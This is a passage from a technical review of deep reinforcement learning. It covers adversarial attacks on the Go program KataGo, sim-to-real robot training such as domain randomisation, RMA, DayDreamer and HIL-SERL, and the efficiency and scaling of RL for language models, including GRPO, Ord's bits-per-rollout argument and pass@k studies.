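A defender of deep RL can reply that nobody plays Go perfectly. If researchers could freeze a professional's play and train an attacker against it for months, they would probably find weaknesses there too. Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weaknesses, because no computer can play perfectly. They also accepted that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

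Tseng and colleagues therefore set the more modest standard that a program should not lose through mistakes a person of ordinary skill would avoid. KataGo fails this standard, since an amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time. People can also change their play after a loss, while the KataGo networks in these experiments stayed fixed. The defences that Tseng and colleagues suggest for future work include letting a program keep learning while it is under attack.

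The other reply is that KataGo's average strength remained superhuman. Its network is competitive with top professionals even without search, and people can still use it as a strong practice partner or to analyse their games. But the attacks show that a high win rate against ordinary opponents is weak evidence of how a system will perform in the worst case, which matters more when someone has a reason to look for a weakness.

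Playing against humans may not reveal such weaknesses. Niemeijer had three weeks to find one in Ataraxos, and one of the top Generals.io players played that game's agent 256 times. But enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the rings before their attacker did.

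## Robots: from simulation to hardware, and learning on the robot itself

The criticism that deep reinforcement learning needs too much data is hard to dismiss in robotics. OpenAI Five could play half a billion games of Dota 2 because computers can run many copies of the game at once. A robot moves at normal speed, can break when it falls, and usually needs someone to put everything back in place before it tries again. Engineers can avoid most real trials by training in a simulator, but the learned behaviour must then generalise to a real robot, which never behaves exactly like the simulated one.

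### The gap between simulation and reality

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) gives three reasons for the gap between simulation and hardware in walking robots: the simulated robot differs from the physical one, real ground varies far more than simulated ground, and simulators handle contact and soft surfaces badly. Differences in appearance matter too. In OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), a network trained on simulated pictures to judge a cube's orientation had an error of about 4 degrees on simulated pictures and 129 degrees on real ones, no better than random guessing.

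The standard remedy is domain randomisation. The simulator varies friction, masses, delays, lighting and other settings at random, so the network trains on many slightly different worlds and the real one may look like another variation. CoinRun's generator does something similar with the layout of levels. When Akkaya and colleagues randomised the lighting, textures and camera positions, the network's error on real pictures fell to 8 degrees. Its error on simulated pictures rose from 4 to 7 degrees because the problem was harder to learn.

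### OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand

The same team trained a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. A standard program worked out the solution, and the policy only had to carry it out by rotating the top face a quarter turn or flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. The policy earned 5 points for each completed rotation or flip, lost 20 for dropping the cube, and received smaller rewards for getting closer to the next goal. It trained with PPO, entirely in simulation. Over several months, 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines generated about 13,000 years of experience.

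Engineers had previously chosen the ranges for domain randomisation by hand, testing each choice on the robot. Akkaya and colleagues automated this. Training starts in a single simulated world that matches measurements of the real hand. From time to time, the program fixes one setting, such as friction, at the top or bottom of its current range, draws the other settings at random and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them, then widens the range there if the average is above an upper threshold or narrows it if the average is below a lower one. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8), and the cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres.

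The researchers compared the two approaches on an easier task, turning a plain block to a series of 50 target positions. In simulation, the policy with hand-chosen ranges reached 42.5 targets on average, slightly more than the 40.5 reached by a policy with automatic ranges and the same training time. On the real hand, it averaged only 2.7, while the policy with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. The researchers also retested a policy from an earlier project. Its average on the real hand had fallen from 18.8 targets to 4.0, presumably because the engineers had since modified the hand and the rest of the set-up.

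For the Rubik's Cube, each policy had ten trials on the real hand. Each trial started with a solved cube, which the hand had to scramble in 43 steps (26 turns and 17 flips). This is as hard as solving a scrambled cube, and almost every scrambled cube can be solved in fewer than 26 turns. The table also shows how often each policy completed the first 22 steps, which is equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 turns.

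| Policy | Average steps completed (maximum 50) | First 22 steps | All 43 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks of training | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy, using cameras alone | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

(The maximum is 50 because a successful trial continued with the steps in reverse.)

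The 20% in the table is two successes in ten trials. Those trials used a modified cube whose internal sensors reported each face's angle. When the hand relied on cameras to read the cube, it never completed the sequence, even though the researchers had cut a corner off each centre sticker to make the angles easier to see.

The researchers also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The policy had not trained for any of this but still managed several turns and flips each time. The researchers did not measure how much its performance dropped, so these tests show some robustness but not its extent.

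The researchers measured adaptation more carefully in simulation. The policy has a memory, and its weights stay fixed during a trial. Across 10,000 trials of flipping the cube, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds. Erasing the memory partway through a trial made the policy slower again for a while. When the researchers disabled one of the hand's joints, failures jumped and then gradually became rarer. After the policy had handled the cube for a few seconds, another network could predict from its memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80% accuracy. The policy had therefore learned to infer properties of the cube and hand.

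Tessler cited this hand as evidence that deep RL works outside its training conditions, and it is, but training it took an enormous amount of simulated experience. In the block task, policies that began with wide, fixed ranges of conditions also took longer to learn than one whose ranges grew as it improved. Akkaya and colleagues suspected that with a hard enough task and wide enough ranges, a policy starting from scratch would never learn.

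### Walking robots that work out what they are standing on

Domain randomisation can also make a policy overcautious. A robot that cannot tell whether it is on ice or rough concrete has to move in a way that is tolerable on both. Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), a method from Kumar and colleagues, lets a four-legged robot estimate its conditions as it walks.

The walking policy is first trained in simulation with PPO and given information that a real robot would not have. This information is 17 numbers describing the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. A small network compresses them to eight numbers, which the policy uses along with the positions of the robot's joints.

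On the real robot, a second network has to estimate those eight numbers from the last half second of movement. How a joint responds to a command depends on the load and the ground, so the difference between the commanded and actual movement gives a clue about both. The researchers train this network by supervised learning, since the simulator supplies the right answers. During training, the simulated robot walks using the network's own estimates, which are poor at first, so the training data include stumbles that would be rare if the robot always walked well.

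The walking policy trained on 1.2 billion simulated steps, which took about a day on a desktop computer with one graphics processor and would have taken over four months on a real robot. In simulated tests with somewhat wider conditions than in training, RMA succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a policy with plain domain randomisation and 76.2% for one that received the true eight numbers. The half second of movement therefore supplied most of the missing information.

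Kumar and colleagues then used the policy on a real robot, a 12-kilogram Unitree A1, without further training. It crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing. It walked down a flight of steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although its training had not included stairs, and crossed an oily patch in 90%. It could also carry 12 kilograms, twice the heaviest load in training. Without the second network, the robot rarely fell under loads above 8 kilograms but did not move forward.

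These are good results for zero-shot generalisation, though each indoor test had only about five trials. The robot had no camera, and it could fall after a sudden drop on the stairs or when rocks blocked several legs at once. The researchers also built in a good deal of knowledge through the reward, which had ten terms, including penalties for wasted energy, jerky movement and slipping feet. The robot learned to stand still when the full penalties applied from the start, so the researchers introduced the penalties gradually.

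### Fewer steps or less time

The RMA result also shows why many roboticists accept an algorithm that needs a lot of data. If a simulator can produce four months of walking in a day, the training time matters more than the number of steps. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2026) compared the two measures by training three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. The algorithms were PPO; SAC (soft actor-critic), which trains a policy alongside Q-learning-style value estimates and reuses stored experience; and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned world model.

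SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer steps than PPO to reach a good score, but PPO often took less time because it collected experience from 2,048 copies of the task at once, while the other two each ran a single copy. Hamed and colleagues chose these set-ups because they are the usual ones, so the comparison is useful to someone choosing ready-made software. It does not show whether PPO would still be faster if all three ran many copies in parallel, as other researchers have begun to do with SAC.

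The same study tested domain randomisation at several widths. In the narrowest, masses stayed within 15% of their normal values, and in the widest they ranged from half to 1.8 times normal. It then tested each policy, without further training, under 15 sets of conditions close to normal and 15 further away. Randomisation often helped, but it did not consistently favour any of the three algorithms, and wider ranges were not reliably better even when they covered the test conditions. In a task where a simulated finger spins an object, policies trained on narrow ranges did well under conditions outside those ranges.

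This seems to conflict with the Rubik's Cube results, where the widest ranges worked best. The results probably differ because OpenAI's program trained for months and widened a range only when the policy performed well enough, while Hamed and colleagues kept each range fixed. Hamed and colleagues also used the best of several training runs and tested only in simulation, so their findings still need checking on real robots.

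### Twenty minutes in the park

Data efficiency matters again when the robot learns on its own hardware. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained the same model of robot, the A1, to walk from scratch in about 20 minutes, without first training it in simulation. It needed about 20,000 steps, or 17 minutes of movement. It learned to walk in all four runs on flat ground, and also learned on a foam mattress, deep bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. Another group had trained a robot to walk in 20 minutes in a simulator, but used 80 hours of experience from many simulated robots at once.

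The method was a version of SAC with a replay ratio of 20. As with the Atari agents, making this many updates works well only with some protection against overfitting. Smith and colleagues tried several standard techniques in simulation and found that most worked about equally well. They also had to write software fast enough for a laptop to complete all 20 updates in the twentieth of a second between actions.

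The robot's networks started from scratch, but other parts of the system did not. The researchers limited how far each joint could move from a sensible standing pose, and in simulation the robot made no progress without this limit. They had also tuned the motor controller in simulation, and they used a ready-made policy to get the robot back on its feet after a fall. They also had to correct the reward, because it first measured speed in the direction the robot's body was pointing, and the robot learned to dive onto its head.

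RMA used about 12,000 times as much walking as Smith and colleagues did, but it produced one policy for many kinds of ground. Smith and colleagues trained separately on each surface and did not test whether a robot that had learned on the lawn could walk on the mattress. Their result is strong evidence that deep RL can learn one task from little data, but it does not answer the complaint about generalisation. They argue that a robot that can learn this quickly can keep learning wherever it is, whereas engineers cannot foresee everything a simulator should include.

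### An hour with a world model

*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) applied Dreamer, which trains a policy inside a learned world model, to four real robots with the same settings. An A1 that started on its back learned to roll over, stand up and walk in an hour, without a simulator, a ready-made policy for getting up, or the kind of joint limits Smith and colleagues used. Ordinary SAC learned only to roll over in that time. Wu and colleagues did build knowledge into the reward function, which rewarded the robot first for being upright, then for having its hips, shoulders and knees in a standing position, and only then for moving forward.

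After the robot had learned to walk, the researchers began pushing it with a pole. Within ten more minutes of training, it could withstand light pushes and quickly get up after hard ones.

Learning from camera images took longer. One robot arm learned to move balls between two bins at 2.5 balls a minute after eight hours, and a cheaper arm moved a soft object 3.1 times a minute after ten hours. Both approached the speed of people controlling the arm by hand. Rainbow and PPO learned only to pick up an object and drop it back in the same bin. The researchers had simplified the first task by making the gripper open automatically above the correct bin. In the second, they tied the object to the gripper with string to make it less likely to get stuck in a corner.

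The cheaper arm stood near large windows and had trained after dark. At sunrise, its performance collapsed in the bright light, although the physical task was the same and a person would hardly have noticed the change. The arm recovered after about five hours of further training, roughly half the time it had taken to learn from scratch, and then did better than before. It was therefore able to adapt to the new lighting, despite failing at zero-shot generalisation. Wu and colleagues also list wear on the hardware from hours of practice as a limitation.

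### Demonstrations and corrections

A robot would take far too long to learn to assemble a computer if it had to find each success by chance. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which people help the robot during training. Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task. The robot then practises while a person watches and takes over with a hand-held controller when it gets into trouble. Each update draws half its data from the demonstrations and half from the practice. The only positive reward comes at the end of an attempt, from a separate network trained to recognise success from pictures.

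With HIL-SERL, the robot succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks, including inserting a memory card, fitting a car dashboard with two arms and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Training took one to two and a half hours for most tasks and six hours for fitting a timing belt onto pulleys. Policies that only imitated people succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average, and in 2% on the timing belt, although on most tasks they had as many demonstrations and corrections as HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL also completed tasks almost twice as fast as the imitation policies on average, because the discount factor favours finishing early.

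For three of the tasks, Luo and colleagues removed the human help. The table shows success rates.

| Task | Imitation alone | RL without human help | RL with demonstrations only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard | 41% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Sparse reward was a problem for the robot when it learned without human help. When people helped, it did better than it could have by learning from their examples alone, which supports Kurenkov's argument for starting from demonstrations.

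HIL-SERL also benefited from a vision network pretrained on photographs and a low-level controller that kept the forces safe. The robot measured its position relative to where it started, so a policy could still succeed if the target moved. The researchers showed it recovering after someone knocked an object out of its gripper, but did not measure how often it recovered. Each policy could do only one task. According to *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), this system and its successors do not explicitly deal with changes in what the robot sees. Such a change stopped the arm at sunrise.

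### Practice for large pretrained policies

Since 2025, much of the work has begun with a policy already trained on many tasks. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Researchers usually build one by training a model of images and text to imitate recordings of people operating robots. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO-FT*, write that such models generalise well across tasks but are consistently too unreliable for real use. They use reinforcement learning to make them more reliable on tasks such as hitting a pool ball into a pocket.

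*π*0.6* (2025), from the American robotics start-up Physical Intelligence, explains why imitation is not enough. A small mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly different from any in its training data, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake. The company therefore lets the robot practise while a person corrects its worst errors.

Its method, Recap, has to identify which actions caused a success or failure. For instance, a robot that grips part of an espresso machine at the wrong angle fails only later, when it tries to insert the part. Recap trains a value network to predict how many steps remain until the task is finished. It labels an action good if it makes the prediction better than expected, and bad if it makes the prediction worse. The policy then trains on all the actions and their labels, and when the robot is working, the software prompts it for actions with the good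 label.

Practice more than doubled the robot's success rate and its number of successes per hour at making espresso, one of the hardest tasks. The robot also made drinks from 5:30 am to 11:30 pm, folded 50 unfamiliar pieces of laundry in a home that was new to it, and assembled 59 boxes in a chocolate factory. These runs show that the policy could work for hours outside the laboratory. But the company presented them as video demonstrations and did not compare success rates in familiar and new places, so the runs do not show the size of the generalisation gap.

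Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a later method that needs much less practice. The large model stays fixed and supplies a compact summary of what it perceives and a suggested movement. A small network learns to adjust that movement, using hundreds of updates a second. Learning to plug in an Ethernet cable took 15 minutes of robot data, or two hours in total including resets and other delays. The median attempt then took 66 time steps, compared with 228 for the original model and 146 for a person controlling the robot. The method improves only the most delicate part of a task, and the large model must already be able to do the rest.

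In a third result on real robots, *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) used feedback from a world model to improve a policy learned by imitation. The policy's average success rate on four tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1%, compared with 61.4% for an earlier Physical Intelligence model. The gains were uneven. Success on one task involving a cup rose from 33.3% to 83.3%, but pushing a T-shaped block into place still failed about half the time.

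Pretraining helps when reward is sparse because the policy already succeeds occasionally. A policy that succeeds in 3% of attempts gets its first reward after about 33 attempts on average. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning in simulation reached high success rates even on tasks that started at about 3%. Practice can also replace demonstrations. In *πRL* (2025), a model given only a few demonstrations per task reached 98.3% on simulated tasks after reinforcement learning, compared with 96.9% for imitation with the full set of demonstrations. This saves human effort, but the simulated practice takes many more attempts.

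### Does practice carry over to new situations?

The evidence so far mostly suggests that practice on particular tasks broadens a policy rather than narrowing it. RL4VLA (2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning in familiar and altered scenes, and *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reran its training with similar results. In familiar scenes, success was about 78% with imitation and 94% with reinforcement learning. In altered scenes, it was about 55% and 75%. The gap between familiar and altered scenes shrank only from 23 percentage points to 19, so most of the improvement in altered scenes may reflect a policy that had become better at the task.

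*Qwen-VLA* (2026) tested whether practice in one simulator affects performance elsewhere. After reinforcement learning in that simulator alone, the model kept its performance on other sets of tasks and improved slightly on some. This suggests that the training did not make the model forget what it had learned, but the slight improvements fall well short of learning a new skill.

The most striking reports of new skills concern tasks the robot had not practised. *π0.7* (2026) reports that Physical Intelligence's later model could use unfamiliar kitchen appliances and fold laundry with a robot for which it had no laundry-folding data. It also matched models trained specially for particular tasks. The laundry-folding skill must have come from training on other robots and tasks, and Physical Intelligence describes this as the first sign that its models can recombine skills to solve new problems.

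## Language models trained by reinforcement learning: how much each attempt teaches

Like the large robot policies, language models can already do part of the job when reinforcement learning begins. Companies first train them to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make them better at solving maths problems, writing programs and finishing long tasks on a computer. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and a rollout is a complete answer, which may run to thousands of tokens.

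Most of this training uses tasks that a program can mark, so researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For a maths problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. New attempts are easy to generate, as in Dota 2, but each takes a lot of computation and produces only one reward, at the end.

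### Learning from a group of attempts

One of the most common algorithms is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, typically 8 or 16, and GRPO gives each answer an advantage, a number that shows how it compares with the rest of the group. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, define it as

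A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the answer's reward, μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. (They also add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose two of eight answers are right. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The policy gradient makes every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The group average serves as the baseline, so GRPO does not need the separate value network that PPO uses. Some versions, such as the one in *POPE* (2026), leave out the division by σ.

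The model often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and by the later updates it differs from the model that wrote them. GRPO therefore borrows a limit from PPO. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write PPO's objective for each token as

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the objective stops favouring a token in a good answer once its probability has risen by 20%.

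If all eight answers are wrong, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, as in the ten-choice problem. The same happens if all eight are right, and training programs often discard both kinds of group.

### At most one bit per attempt

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, compared how much information a language model can learn from reinforcement learning and from pretraining in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measured this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A language model chooses each token from 50,000 to 100,000 possibilities, so it takes about 16 bits to specify one. In pretraining, the model sees the correct next token at every position and can learn at most about 16 bits from each. The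 real figure is lower because the next token is partly predictable, and Ord puts it at about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns only whether a whole rollout succeeded, which is at most one bit. An early version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens for each problem from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, and a later version wrote about 23,000. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Ord thinks a rollout may run to a million tokens for tasks that take people hours, which would lower the maximum by another factor of 100.

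Even one bit is optimistic, because a result that the model could have predicted carries less information. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the average information in a pass-or-fail mark is the binary entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The table also shows how often a group of eight answers contains both successes and failures, without which GRPO learns nothing.

| Pass rate | Bits per rollout | Groups of eight with mixed results |
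|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.8% |

At a pass rate of 0.1%, the model needs about 88 rollouts to gain one bit of information, so it learns most slowly from the problems it finds hardest. Self-play avoids this by keeping the chance of winning close to 50%. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) describes a way to get a similar effect on checkable tasks by restarting the model partway through an earlier attempt. This moves the pass rate closer to 50% on problems the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

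Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives a short proof that the limit applies to the whole update, even though an update changes billions of weights. In a policy gradient, the update is a direction multiplied by the advantage. The direction depends only on what the model wrote, not on whether the answer was right. All the new information about the reward is in the advantage, so the update cannot contain more than the advantage does. This limit applies to policy gradients but not to all reinforcement learning, since a world-model agent such as DreamerV3 also learns from what it observes on the way to the reward.

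### Objections to counting bits

The figures are upper limits, and Ord warns that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. He also points out that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always useful, whereas much of pretraining goes into predicting things like the exact wording of a hasty online comment. A checker can also provide more than one bit by giving partial credit, for example for the share of tests a program passes.

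The information from individual attempts also varies widely around the average. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a failure provides only 0.0014 bits, but a success provides about 10. By this measure, a success provides as much information as being shown an equally unlikely correct answer, but the model needs about a thousand attempts to find one.

A few bits can also make a large difference to a score. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that picking one of eight finished training runs adds at most three bits of information about the right answers, since three bits are enough to number the runs. The best run may still score far above the others.

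### Why a few bits can be enough

Some researchers reply that the bits a model gets from reinforcement learning are more useful than those from pretraining because they all concern the task. Pretraining teaches a model a little about everything people write, and solving a maths problem needs only a small part of that. The reward then adjusts a model that already has the necessary language and mathematics. An Atari agent that starts from scratch has to learn everything from reward, including how to interpret images, so it needs far more experience. On this view, reinforcement learning could never have taught a language model English, but it can improve the pretrained model considerably within tens to thousands of updates.

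Thinking Machines tested how large the adjustment has to be. Ordinary training can change every number in a model's weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers. An adapter of the type called LoRA leaves each matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant and training changes only B and A. At rank 1, the smallest size, B is a single column and A a single row. A 4,096-by-4,096 table has nearly 17 million entries, but a rank-1 adapter changes it using only 8,192 numbers. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems by reinforcement learning, rank-1 adapters did as well as full training. In supervised learning on large datasets, small adapters did worse than full training, apparently because they lacked the capacity to store everything they were taught.

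The model made about 320,000 attempts, 32 at each of 10,000 problems, so at one bit per attempt it received at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had about 3 million adjustable numbers, and earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits in each, or about 6 million bits in total. The result matches the information argument's prediction, but it does not confirm the figure of one bit per attempt, because the adapter would have had enough room even at ten bits per attempt.

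Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which keeps the successful rollouts and trains the model to predict every token in them. They trained a small network to reduce a long string of letters to a single letter using invented rewriting rules, such as one that lets it replace "dff" with "b". Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving and ended well ahead.

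This is not a counterexample to the limit, because both methods learn which rollouts succeeded from the same mark. But it shows that a learning signal at every token is not enough to make training better. A successful rollout can contain bad steps, and rejection fine-tuning copies those too. GRPO also uses the failures. Suppose that n of the G rollouts in a group succeed, and that some step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that GRPO makes the step more likely if it is more common among the successes, that is, if

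k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

is positive. If four of eight rollouts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and three of the failures, the result is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could check every step the networks took. The network trained by rejection fine-tuning made many more invalid rewrites than the one trained with GRPO.

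### Training on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math repeatedly on a single maths problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score, and training on two gave 74.8%.

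One effective training problem asks how fast the wind must blow to put a given pressure on a sail. The model could nearly solve it before training. It gave the correct answer, 12.7, in 58% of its attempts, but gave the answer key's 12.8 in only 6%. Within 100 updates it matched the answer key almost every time, yet its scores on other problems kept rising slowly for more than 1,000 updates.

The model made 1,024 attempts at the problem for every training step, so this is less data-efficient than it looks. It had made more than a million attempts, far more than the thousands that Patel complained about, before it began to overfit. Its reasoning on that problem then turned into a mixture of correct calculation and multilingual gibberish, though its answers to other problems remained readable.

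Wang and colleagues also attribute much of the improvement, for some problems, to the model learning to present its answers in the expected format rather than getting better at mathematics. They found the same when training on the full set. Training with no reward, using only a term that encourages more varied output, raised the model's MATH500 score by 27.4 points, compared with 37.6 for training on the single problem. The choice of model also matters. Thinking Machines avoided Qwen models in its main maths experiments because their pretraining included data meant to improve their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. However, Wang and colleagues also saw gains in a Llama model.

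These experiments support the view that language models gain most of their ability during pretraining. They also show that a model's benchmark score can rise a lot even when the model has learned little that is new.

### What more computation buys

Companies can improve a reasoning model by giving it more reinforcement learning, or by letting it write more tokens before it answers, which uses more inference compute. Ord compared the two in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), using charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. With 100 times more inference compute, o1's score on the AIME rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in training raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Ord concluded that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement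 learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

The figure is rounded. A gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase would take a model from 20% to 80% with about 4,300 times more training. A later OpenAI chart, covering o1 and its successor o3, fits Ord's estimate somewhat better, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because companies had spent so little on it. If it accounts for 1% of a model's training cost, using ten times as much raises the total by only 9%. But xAI, the company behind the Grok models, suggested in July 2025 that it was using as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before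 this kind of scaling became too expensive.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve. But it objects that the data are limited, because Ord estimated the slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes. Ord's revised paper partly answers this with a version of the o1 chart that has relative numbers on its axes, which confirm the hundredfold ranges, but the data are still only a few points from one company's models.

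Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training method. In one study, at much smaller scales, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in computation. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was such a small part of the cost. The estimate therefore describes the methods of 2024 and 2025 and is a poor basis for predicting where later methods will stop improving.

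The cost of inference is also falling quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 could match that score with about 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models.

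The information argument does not fully explain Ord's result. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less informative than pretraining, it would need more computation to begin with, but each further tenfold increase could still help as much as it does in pretraining. Longer answers might explain part of the difference. If the length of the model's answers grows in proportion to the number of updates, 100 times more computation allows only ten times as many updates.

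### New abilities or better odds?

If reinforcement learning makes only a small adjustment, it may just make a model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue and colleagues tested this using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models, known as base models, overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts.

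An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% but lowers it on B to zero, so the average success rate for a single attempt rises from 3% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

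Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. An answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The results were similar on coding problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely to pass the tests.

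Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could already have produced them, although they checked only two problems. They concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time did not give models new ways of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, did extend what the small model could solve.

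*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this for short training runs. It examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and about 60% of them within four. But when training continued for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under lenient marking. This suggests that longer training can improve the reasoning too.

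A model can learn to solve new problems even while its pass@256 falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem the model solves in one of eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise the figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so hurt its performance on other problems. In their experiment, training for 20 passes through the data instead of 5 raised the single-attempt score on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

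Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Training on these problems requires a method that penalises wrong answers directly, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group is wrong.

### Getting past the first success

Testing whether a model can learn something new requires problems it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that ordinary training on such problems produces no successful examples to reinforce. Researchers have therefore had to find other ways for the model to start learning from them.

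In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots. They invented a programming language for the puzzles so that the model could not have seen any solutions in pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every test puzzle in 128 attempts. Training it using GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Giving partial credit for each test case passed helped for about 100 steps, but the model still almost never wrote a completely correct program.

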